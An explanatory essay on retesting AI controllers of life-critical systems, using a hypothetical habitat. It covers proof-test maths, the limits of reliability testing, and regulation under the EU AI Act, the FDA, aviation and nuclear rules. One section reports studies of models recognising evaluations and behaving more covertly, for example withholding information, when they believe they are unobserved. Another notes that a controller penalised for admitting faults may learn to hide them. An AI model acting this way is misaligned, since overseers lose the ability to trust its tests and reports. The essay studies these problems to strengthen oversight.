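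*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions of a program can fail together. One reason, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), is that different programmers may misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that even very different models fail together if they all rely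 on the same faulty measurements. A second monitor in the habitat should therefore have its own gas sensor and computer, and preferably use a simple physical calculation instead of another language model.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the controller has degraded. They ask it, and it detects its own faults as often as Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, 20% of the time. Assume a false alarm rate of 1%, which the 100 trials without a false alarm don't rule out. The chance of a fault after a clean report is then

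(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8.2%

| Check | Chance of a fault after a report of trouble | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: detects 20%, 1% false alarms | 69% | 8.2% |
| Vague question: detects 42%, 20% false alarms | 19% | 7.5% |
| Outside test: detects 95%, 1% false alarms | 91% | 0.6% |

The detection rate for the outside test is an assumption, and the self-report figures are probably generous, since real degradation may be harder to notice than an injected concept. Even so, if a system reports a problem, that clearly justifies an investigation, which could begin with known-answer tests and a comparison with the restored copy. A clean report hardly changes the odds that the system has degraded, so it shouldn't replace or delay an outside test.

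If the controller learns every night, the engineers should be careful how they respond when it admits a fault. If training penalises each admission, the controller may learn to stop reporting faults, much as Cursor's programming model learned to put off risky edits.

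## How often to retest, and what the test must show

An outside test shows whether the habitat's controller works that day. A fault that appears the next morning can stay hidden until the next test, so the engineers have to decide how long the residents may depend on the controller between tests.

### The proof-test rule

Safety engineers face the same decision with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a valve that should shut off a gas pipe. Nobody can tell by looking at the valve whether it would still close, so engineers operate it at regular intervals and repair it if it fails. They call this proof testing.

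Suppose hidden failures arise at a constant rate of λ a year, and a test every T years finds all of them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, treat the equipment as good as new after each test. The chance that it has failed t years later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

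share of time in a failed state ≈ λT / 2

Put another way, the average failure happens halfway between two tests and stays hidden for the remaining half.

If the controller loses its ability to handle leaks once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. It would then be unable to handle leaks 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests. The approximation overestimates this share over long intervals. For ten years without a test, it gives 50%, while the exact average is 37%. The 0.1 is an assumption, and NIST's survey of monitoring lists the right monitoring frequency as an open question.

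*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, limits the rule to equipment that is needed no more than once a year. The rule therefore fits the response to a leak. If leaks happen every two years and the engineers test yearly, the chance of a leak happening while the controller is failed is about 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% a year. The rule doesn't fit the routine work of adjusting the air every few seconds, where a failure takes effect at once. For such work, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFH* gives another measure, the average frequency of dangerous failures. Routine control also needs continuous monitoring, because a monthly test won't protect the residents if the carbon dioxide filters stop the day after it.

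Testing more often also has a cost if the controller has to stop each time. When a test takes d years (a small fraction), the total time without a working controller is λT/2 + d/T, which is smallest when

T = √(2d / λ)

For a four-hour test and a λ of 0.1, the best interval is 35 days, which leaves the habitat without a working controller about 1% of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to 2.5%. A planned stop is less dangerous than a hidden failure because the crew know about it, so testing somewhat more often than every 35 days may be worthwhile.

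### Faults that the test cannot find

*Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls it overly optimistic for many applications to assume that a test reveals every hidden failure. One reason is that deliberately upsetting a process to test its protection is often impractical or dangerous. The habitat's engineers, for example, cannot safely let carbon dioxide build up around sixty people to see whether the controller reacts.

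Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore divide failures into a share c that the test can find and a remainder that stays hidden until an overhaul, every T_o years:

share of time in a failed state ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT_o/2

Suppose the controller fails at a rate of 0.1 per year, monthly tests can find the fault types behind 90% of failures, and nobody overhauls the controller for ten years. Faults the tests can find add about 0.4% to the average probability that the controller is in a failed state. Faults they can't find add 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 5%, averaged over the ten years.

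| Test interval | Test finds 100% of failures | Test finds 99% | Test finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Monthly | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Weekly | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

With 90% coverage, testing weekly instead of monthly barely reduces the time the system spends in a failed state. Raising the monthly test's coverage to 99% reduces that time by more than four fifths.

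These figures apply only if the test misses the same kinds of fault every time. If it missed a random 10% of faults, next month's test would probably find them, and the total would be only about 0.5%. But a test that feeds the controller simulated gas readings will never find a sensor that reads low, however often the engineers run it.

An overhaul limits how long a fault can last if the monthly test misses it. The engineers could load the approved copy onto new hardware, recalibrate the sensors against bottled gas and repeat the original approval tests. If they did this every two years and it cleared the faults that the monthly test misses, the contribution from those faults would fall from 5% to 1%. Any fault that was in the approved copy from the start would remain after the overhaul.

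### Whether the risk rises with age

A constant λ means that a ten-year-old controller is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. For parts that wear out, engineers often use a Weibull curve instead:

chance of failure by age t = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^k)

The scale η sets how long failures take to appear, and the shape k sets how the risk changes with age. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, failures are concentrated early in life, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent over time.

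With a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years, the chance of failure in the first year is about 1%. For a system that is still sound at the start of its fifth year, the chance of failing during that year is

1 − e^(−(5² − 4²) / 10²) ≈ 8.6%

If a system's failure rate at age t years is t/50 a year, a system still working after nine years has a 17% chance of failing in its tenth. To keep the share of time spent in a failed state at 0.5%, engineers would have to test the system every six months at age one, every five weeks at age five, and every 18 days at age ten.

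Nobody has established how the failure rate of AI systems changes with age. Some of the prediction models that Vela and colleagues followed got worse gradually, some suddenly and some not at all. Many of ByteDance's faulty GPUs failed early, and many others failed after about a year. Frozen weights are no reason to expect the failure rate to rise with age, though the chips and sensors around them may be. Updates can also introduce faults at any age, as they did at Anthropic. The case for extra tests is stronger when a system has changed than when it is old.

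### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The number of trials depends on what the engineers want to claim. If a system completes about 3/r trials without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r (the rule of three). To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials with no failures, about 47,000 if the test allows one failure, or about 63,000 if it allows two.

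The trials have to be representative. If the controller always gives the same output for the same input, replaying one leak 30,000 times adds nothing to playing it once. The engineers have to vary the size and place of the leak, the number of people nearby and the condition of the pumps, in roughly the proportions expected in real leaks.

### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is too high for many systems that can kill. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours. A system that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000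 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs one at a time and extrapolating from the improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

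Running several separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test will most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

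Systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly are an exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. The habitat's controller reads its sensors every five seconds, so by the same formula one computer would need about 23,000 years to test it, and ten thousand computers would need a little over two years.

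Butler and Finelli assumed that a test could rarely use more than ten specimens. Software is easy to copy, so engineers today may be able to run far more trials, but these would show only how the controller behaves in the simulator. If the programmers who wrote the simulator left out one way in which a door seal can fail, trillions of trials won't show how the controller deals with it. Extra copies also can't replace running time. Ten thousand Patriot batteries that each ran for an hour would not have revealed an error that became dangerous after 20 hours. The engineers can partly make up for the missing running time by loading the controller's present log and memory into every copy.

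Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The habitat's certificate should give the failure rate that the trials support, even if it looks unimpressive. Claiming a lower rate would require evidence other than testing.

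### What a sound retest includes

The retest should cover the whole chain from the air to the valves. Where every component has to work, engineers can calculate each one's chance of failure and add these to get a rough total, as in HSE's example. Suppose the software and the valves each have a λ of 0.1. If the engineers test the software monthly but the valves only yearly, the total is 0.4% + 5% = 5.4%, nearly all of it from the valves. A full test should start with gas of known composition at the sensor and end with a valve moving, with the controller using its current memory, instructions and settings.

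The test should also cover each kind of emergency separately, because trials with leaks don't show how the system handles fires. About 300 successful trials of one kind support a claim that the failure rate for that kind is below 1%. To make that claim about five kinds at once, with 95% confidence that all five claims are true, the engineers need about 460 successful trials of each, or 2,300 in total.

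Engineers should set the pass mark before testing and count every attempt. A controller that fails on 1% of leaks still has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to handle 300 in a row. If the engineers blame each failure on bad luck and try again, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After a repair, they need to test it on fresh cases, because the repair may work only on the cases that prompted it.

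Tests on a fixed schedule are there to find faults that nobody suspects. The engineers shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test when:

- somebody replaces a chip or sensor, or changes the software, instructions or settings
- the number of residents or their daily routine moves outside the range that the last test covered
- a monitor raises an alarm, or the controller itself reports trouble
- another habitat finds a fault in the same model

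### Models that recognise a test

A pass is worth less if the system behaves differently during tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges and 0.5 for guessing. Both the models and the humans found tests easier to spot in records of agents at work than in ordinary chats, which is a problem for testing a life-support agent.

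A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert behaviour in OpenAI models, such as withholding information from users. They found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced this behaviour and that unawareness increased it.

The problem was a practical one by February 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

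How much this weakens a pass depends on what the test was for. A controller that correctly handles 300 simulated leaks can handle such leaks, whether or not it recognised the simulation. But a pass is poor evidence that an agent will respect the crew's oxygen reserve when it believes nobody is checking. If the chance of a problem is 10% before the test, a pass in an outside test that detects 95% of problems reduces that chance to 0.6%. If the agent recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, a pass reduces the chance only to 5.6%.

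A small model that only turns gas readings into valve settings presumably has no concept of a test, but it may still respond differently if simulated readings are smoother than real ones. The engineers can train a simple classifier to tell simulated readings from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the simulated readings should be made more realistic.

### Medicals and age limits for pilots

Aviation combines regular tests with an age limit. Under the US regulation *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* (eCFR), an airline captain's medical certificate lasts 12 months if the captain was under 40 at the examination and 6 months otherwise. By the proof-test rule, halving the interval exactly offsets a doubling of the rate at which hidden conditions arise. *Deterioration of Pilot Flight Skills with Age* notes that airline pilots also generally have simulator checks every six months, so examiners test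 how well pilots fly as well as their health. For pilots over 60, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells airlines to adjust training to keep skill and judgement at an acceptable level.

eCFR's *§ 121.383 Airman* bars pilots from US airline service from their 65th birthday, whatever their test results. The evidence for that age is disputed. In 2025 IATA, the airlines' trade association, proposed a limit of 67 for international flights. It argued that the earlier rise from 60 to 65 had caused no increase in problems (Skores, *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age*). ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, rejected the proposal. It called medical science "inconclusive" on the effects of a higher limit, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025), which adds that Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand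 let pilots keep flying domestic routes for as long as they meet the medical standards. IATA says ICAO's member states broadly supported collecting more data.

### Screening older doctors at Yale

Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut has no retirement age for clinicians, but requires those aged 70 or over to take cognitive and eye tests when they apply for or renew their right to practise there. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported that 18 of the first 141 clinicians tested (12.7%) had deficits that could impair their work. None of the 18 had previously come to the hospital's attention over their ability to practise, according to *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70* (Becker's Hospital Review). The Hospitalist reports that six retired and 12 moved to closely supervised work. The hospital also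 set the retest interval according to the result. HealthLeaders reports that 81 clinicians with normal scores were due for another test in two years, and 34 with marginal scores in one.

Other programmes found very different numbers. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* reports that Hartford HealthCare found some impairment in 14.4% of 160 practitioners. The University of Virginia has screened about 200 since 2011 and significantly changed the practice of only four. Hartford's figure counts test results and Virginia's counts changes to practice, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much the outcome depends on what a hospital does with a low score.

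The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued Yale New Haven in 2020 for age and disability discrimination over its testing of older doctors. Several other hospitals then paused or closed their programmes. In 2022 the commission argued that the hospital had admitted it had no evidence that the policy made patients safer (Bloomberg Law, *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says*, 2022). On 23 October 2026 a federal judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial (Hoff, *EEOC Suit Over Yale's Age-Based Doc Testing Headed To Trial*, 2026).

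According to Duane Morris' *Not On The Papers* (2026), the hospital's side cites an estimate that up to 28% of doctors over 70 are impaired, while the commission's expert puts the rate at age 70 below 5%. If a test correctly classified 90% of impaired doctors and 90% of unimpaired ones, 78% of its positive results would be correct at a rate of 28%, but only 32% at a rate of 5%. The commission's expert also doubts that such tests predict how people perform in real life. The hospital replies that its ordinary performance measures reveal problems only after they occur, when a patient may already have been harmed.

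The 18 clinicians whom nobody had flagged are a good argument for routine testing. But *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* (2022) found that no test protocol had proved consistently reliable at predicting the quality of a doctor's care. This is similar to the objection to giving chatbots a dementia test. The paper favours assessing doctors' actual practice, as some Canadian provinces do. One such programme in Ontario found gross deficiencies in 22% of doctors over 75, 16% of those aged 50 to 74, and 9% of younger ones. A rule that tested only the over-70s would miss every younger doctor with gross deficiencies.

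### What carries over to software

The habitat's engineers have good reason to test the controller routinely, without waiting for a complaint. It also makes sense to base the time until the next test on the last result. That could be the normal interval after a clear pass and a shorter one after a marginal pass. A controller that failed would run only under supervision, if at all.

The case for an age limit is much weaker. Employers judge by age when they consider it impractical to assess people individually, as the hospital does in its defence. Software is comparatively easy to assess individually. The engineers can copy the controller with its log and run a thousand copies through different emergencies overnight, while the original keeps the air safe. They can also run the approved version through the same emergencies for comparison.

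Copying also spreads faults, so a fault in one habitat's model is probably present in every habitat that runs it, whereas one pilot's failed medical is little evidence about other pilots. A copy in a data centre runs on different chips and has no real gas sensors or valves, so the engineers still have to test the chips, sensors and valves in the habitat itself.

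## What regulators require after approval

The habitat's engineers can work out a sensible test interval, but they might skip tests when money is short or nobody has complained. Regulators have three main ways to prevent this. They can give an approval an expiry date, so that the system has to pass a new assessment to stay in service. They can require a reassessment whenever somebody changes the system. Or they can require the maker to monitor the system for as long as people use it.

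The choice matters most when the system's environment changes but its model doesn't. Suppose the habitat's population grows from sixty to ninety while the controller's weights, software and sensors stay as approved, and its oxygen forecasts become unreliable. A rule triggered only by changes to the product wouldn't apply. A four-year expiry date would lead to a test, but on average two years after the trouble begins, and the test would help only if it simulated ninety residents. Monitoring could reveal the problem within weeks, provided the maker collects the right data and acts on them.

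### Accuracy over the lifecycle in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses all three methods. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep the electricity supply safe. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy and robustness, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives later tests a baseline. Participants in NIST's workshops doubted that organisations had one. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs, as they could through the habitat's log.

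*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness often includes coping with changed input data, for example when a hospital's new X-ray machine produces different-looking images. On that reading, a provider has some responsibility for handling drift. But the article doesn't specify how far accuracy may fall before a system stops performing "consistently", or how often the system must be tested.

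### When a change counts

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change to an AI system that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects whether the system complies. A change of intended purpose also counts. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples.

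The arrival of thirty extra residents doesn't change the AI system, so it doesn't trigger a reassessment, but retraining the controller to cope with them might. The rule can therefore create more work for a provider that repairs a degraded model than for one that leaves it alone.

Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. A controller that learns every night could meet these conditions if its documents describe what the learning may alter and how well the updated controller must perform.

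Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the past twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between groups of applicants. In another version, the vendor replaces the language model underneath the software with a newer one. Whether such updates count depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later reassessments by defining that assessment broadly. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the question. (CERRE's series had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its content.)

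CERRE also shows how updating one system can degrade another. A hospital uses system A to score patients' risk before surgery and system C to monitor them on the ward afterwards. System C sounds its alarm sooner for patients whom A scored as high-risk. The provider of A then recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance. System A becomes more accurate, but a given score now means something different, so C may sound its alarm too early or too late. C itself has not been changed, and the change to A probably doesn't count as substantial.

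### Monitoring by the provider

Monitoring can detect both the hospital's problem and the habitat's. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. According to Recital 155, the aim is to let providers take corrective action in time.

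The monitoring duty sets no minimum frequency or alarm level, and the company that does the monitoring also profits from the product. The Act originally provided for a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A voluntary template lets providers fit their plans to their products, but it may make the results harder for outsiders to compare.

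### Which systems need an outside certificate

Some providers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Under *Article 44*, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act), and at most four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Renewal requires a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

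However, few of the sensitive uses need a certificate. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. These self-assessments have no expiry date. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, and their providers can often avoid it by fully applying the official technical standards. The four-year limit on certificates can therefore apply to a face recognition system, but not to a safety system for a city's water supply. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses.

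For AI in regulated products, the procedure depends on the law that covers the product. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body if that law lets the manufacturer rely on technical standards instead.

The habitat's controller doesn't clearly belong to either group, because the infrastructure list doesn't mention breathable air. If the controller counted as a safety component of a machine, the EU's machinery law would apply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on accuracy and monitoring, but the instruction doesn't mention the Act's limits on certificates.

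### Dates, and an exemption for old systems

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the rules on certificates and monitoring, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for certificates. But these rules can have little practical effect until the requirements they enforce apply.

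The Act will cover systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units without certification as long as the design stays the same. The monitoring duty doesn't apply to these systems either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

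For a frozen model in private use, this leaves only a trigger based on product changes, which can't detect changes in the world. It also gives the provider a reason not to improve the design, since a significant improvement would bring the system under the whole Act. Other laws on product safety and liability still apply, but they don't necessarily require anyone to check for drift.

### Medical devices in the United States

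The US Food and Drug Administration generally clears a medical device without an expiry date. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For an AI device, that could mean a new application for each major round of retraining.

A predetermined change control plan avoids this. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

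- a description of the changes it intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release a change that follows it and passes the tests. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists as they take images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the authorisation included a plan for later modifications.

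The FDA's guidance illustrates the limits with a hypothetical monitor for intensive care. The monitor's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it detects at least as many real emergencies as before. If the retrained model meets those conditions and can also predict an emergency before it begins, the manufacturer may release it but needs a new application before advertising the predictions, because the plan didn't cover them.

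Such a plan makes a degraded model easier to repair because it gives the manufacturer permission to update the model. But it doesn't require the manufacturer to do so, or ensure that anybody notices the degradation. As Eglovitch reported, most makers of AI devices don't have a plan.

Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Such reporting works for a device that breaks, but gradual drift may never produce an event that looks like a malfunction. If a model that used to miss 4% of tumours starts to miss 6%, each missed tumour looks like one of the errors already expected.

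On 30 September 2025 the FDA requested public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It wanted practical ways to identify and manage "performance drift", including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's announcement notes that the request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers. The agency also asked about the role of expert human review, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The law firm describes a longer shift in the agency's thinking, from a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to oversight of a product's whole life.

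The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. The request itself therefore created no duty to monitor drift.

Public evidence on how cleared devices perform in use is thin. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. The FDA publishes these summaries when it authorises a device, so the 9% reflects what manufacturers disclosed at approval and excludes any performance data they released later. A hospital that consults a summary will usually find nothing about how well the device continues to perform in service.

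### Aircraft and systems that learn in flight

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that stay fixed after approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers models trained before approval but not those that keep learning in service. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with the learned kind. Neither the EASA guidance nor the FAA roadmap sets out an established way to approve a flight control system that changes its own weights in flight.

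Most of the AI Act, including its rules on certificates and monitoring, doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include consistent performance over the lifecycle, but not the Act's four- and five-year limits on certificates.

In aviation, an aircraft design normally keeps its approval indefinitely, while individual aircraft undergo regular inspections. If somebody discovers a dangerous fault, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of that type of aircraft to act.

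In 2015 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive for a case of software ageing. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous electrical operation, because a counter in the generators' control software would overflow. (A counter of hundredths of a second reaches 2^31, a common limit, after about 248.6 days.) All the generator controllers could shut down at once, since they ran the same software. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until a software fix was ready.

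The directive worked because the manufacturer looked for long-run faults and reported what it found, and the regulator could reach every operator. An expiry date a few years away would not have helped, because the fault takes only 248 days to appear. If one habitat's operators find a fault in its controller, they need a similar way to warn other habitats that use the same model.

### The ten-yearly review of nuclear plants

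Nuclear regulators have long experience of equipment that must stay safe for decades. EU law requires operators to reassess each plant's safety at least every ten years, under the supervision of the national regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that these periodic safety reviews cover 14 topics, including the plant's actual condition, ageing, accident analysis, lessons from other plants, staffing and emergency plans.

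The review compares the plant with current standards and knowledge as well as with its original design. If new research shows that floods at the site could be higher than assumed, an unchanged sea wall may no longer be good enough. Because this kind of review checks whether the original assumptions still hold, it can also detect when a frozen model no longer suits its environment. For the habitat, engineers would check the number of residents, the daily routine and the behaviour of the new sensors before testing the controller.

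In 2021, inspections during the ten-yearly outage of the Civaux 1 nuclear reactor in France revealed unexpected cracks in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. The operator, EDF, shut down other reactors of the same design and found similar damage elsewhere in its fleet. EDF traced much of the problem to the layout of the pipes. The worst-affected designs were among the newest, so a rule requiring inspections of only the oldest plants would have missed them.

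The United States relies more on expiry dates. It licenses reactors for an initial 40 years, can renew a licence for up to 20 more at a time, and inspects reactors continuously throughout. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the original 40 years came from economic and antitrust considerations, not from a technical limit, so an expiry date may be a poor guide to how long equipment remains safe.

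A review of the habitat's controller could copy the breadth of the nuclear review, but ten years between reviews would be far too long, since some prediction models degrade within a year.

### The rules side by side

| System | What triggers reassessment | Who tests | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI with an outside certificate | Expiry after at most four or five years | Notified body | The body suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault in time |
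| EU high-risk AI after a change | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Provider, or a notified body where the law requires one | The provider may not supply the changed system until it complies |
| EU high-risk AI in service | No fixed date, but monitoring throughout the system's life | Provider | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
| US medical devices | A significant change outside an authorised plan | Manufacturer, with review by the FDA | The manufacturer can't release the change, and an unsafe device already in use may face a recall |
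| Aircraft | A design change or a safety problem in service, plus regular inspections | Manufacturer and operators, under EASA or the FAA | The regulator can order repairs or ground the aircraft |
| Nuclear plants in the EU | At least every ten years, as well as major changes | Operator, with review by the national regulator | The regulator can require upgrades or stop operation |

### Should approval expire?

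The best argument for a fixed expiry date is that it works even if nobody notices a problem. Monitoring fails if the provider chooses the wrong measure, goes out of business or prefers not to look for problems. With an expiry date, the system has to stop running unless somebody produces fresh evidence. Collecting that evidence also reveals slow changes that nobody reports, such as a population that grows by a few people a year.

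Mandatory renewal can create a heavy workload, and a renewal date is of little use without enough qualified assessors. EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years. When stricter rules forced manufacturers to recertify older devices, the notified bodies that assess them couldn't keep up, though much of the backlog came from the new rules rather than from expiring certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, partly to prevent device shortages. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews based on risk.

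Expiry can also delay improvements. If an update and a renewal both need an assessor, a provider may hold back a useful fix for months so that one assessment covers both. Change control plans reduce these delays by letting routine fixes go ahead between renewals.

False assurance may be the most serious objection. If the habitat's controller had hidden failures at the rate assumed for the proof tests, one in ten years, and its only check was a perfect test every four years, it would be in a failed state about 18% of the time, with a valid certificate throughout. Many problems also appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Recalls also cover faults that were present from the start, so this figure doesn't measure ageing, but a first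 renewal after five years would come too late for the devices recalled in their first year.

These objections count against relying on long expiry periods alone, but less against a short period combined with monitoring. The habitat's certificate could last a year and depend on a monthly report of test results and current conditions. If a report did not arrive, the certificate would lapse early, and the controller would have to run under human supervision until the engineers retested it.

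## Keeping life support running when its controller is in doubt

If the habitat controller's certificate lapses, the engineers can't switch it off while they retest it, because sixty people go on breathing out carbon dioxide. Something else has to run the filters during the retest, or even during a planned restart. Many other machines can be stopped safely. A lift with a suspected fault can wait at the nearest floor, and a hospital can go back to reading scans without its software.

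The volume of air determines how long residents have before carbon dioxide reaches an unsafe level if the filters stop. In an invented example, the controller normally holds carbon dioxide at 2,000 parts per million (ppm), the safety limit is 5,000 ppm, and the level rises by at most 20 ppm a minute with the filters off. Carbon dioxide would take at least 150 minutes to reach the limit, or at least 300 minutes with twice as much air per person.

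### Who runs the air on the International Space Station

NASA originally expected a central program to supervise the station's whole life-support system. Jones (2019) recounts in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* that designers found this infeasible in the early 1990s, and each machine still has its own conventional controller. The simplest controllers work like a thermostat, comparing a reading with a target and correcting the difference. NASA's 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection, but even this was too difficult to implement, and the agency dropped the requirement in 2006.

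People do the rest of the work. Jones reports that the equipment fails often, is difficult to maintain and takes considerable human effort even in normal operation. According to Parisi (2024), 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of Mission Control monitor data, send commands and coordinate with the crew, and more experts work in back rooms. Vera (2022) describes ground controllers as having near-full command of a vehicle in low Earth orbit. The specialists on the ground don't breathe the station's air, so a build-up of carbon dioxide there can't impair their judgement.

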